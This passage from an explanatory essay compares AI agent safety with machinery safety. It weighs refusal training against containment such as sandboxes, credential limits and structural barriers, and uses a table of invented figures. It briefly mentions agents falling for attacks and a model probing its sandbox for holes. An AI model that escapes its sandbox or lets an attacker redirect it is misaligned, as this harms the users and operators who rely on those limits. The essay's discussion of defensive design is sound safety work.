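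At a rate of 0.09%, an agent that met 10,000 such attacks would still fall for about nine of them. Good behaviour in one setting also may not carry over to another. Jing and colleagues cite work showing that models trained to refuse harmful requests in a chat window remain vulnerable when they act through a browser. Bellay and colleagues say that training from human feedback has clearly succeeded on specific objectives but has a mixed record on general assurance.

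Training and containment mostly address different parts of the risk, since training makes mistakes rarer and containment makes them smaller. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a year and makes a serious mistake in one out of every 1,000, with each mistake costing up to $1 million:

| Measure | Mistakes a year | Most that one mistake can cost | Most that a year's mistakes can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
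| Neither | 10 | $1 million | $10 million |
| Training that prevents nine in ten mistakes | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Limits on access that cap each loss at $10,000 | 10 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Both | 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The numbers are invented, and real limits seldom cap losses so exactly. But the example shows why a small company that could not survive a $1 million loss shouldn't rely on training alone, since one mistake would bankrupt it even if the model were ten times safer.

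Each approach can also make up for the other's failures. A model that doesn't look for holes in its sandbox may never find one that nobody knew about. If an attacker fools the model, the attack can still fail because the model lacks a credential it needs.

Nadella sets aside "the hard problem of alignment", which is matching a model's goals to people's, and starts with containment. This makes sense for Microsoft's customers, who can restrict a model's access but usually can't retrain it. It makes less sense for a developer, whose training affects every customer, even those without a sandbox. Bellay and colleagues want more attention to the system around an agent, but they still include retraining among the remedies.

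### What still applies

Removing hazards by design works for agents despite every way they differ from machines. An agent can't find a credential that doesn't exist anywhere within its reach, however long it searches, and nothing it reads in a document can lead it to take an action it has no power to take. HSE insists that even very reliable protective systems don't replace inherent safety, and it prefers simple technology to complex. For an agent, that means preferring a mail account that can't send to a model that judges every outgoing message.

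The comparison with machinery also holds for barriers that don't depend on good behaviour, though computer security developed the same idea independently. Nadella traces it to a 1970s principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Jing and colleagues find that much recent research on agents likewise tries to enforce boundaries through a system's structure instead of through instructions in a prompt.

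Agents need regular testing at least as much as machines do, but a fixed schedule is a poor way to time the tests. A yearly inspection suits a valve that corrodes slowly, whereas an agent can become dangerous the day it gets a new model or tool.
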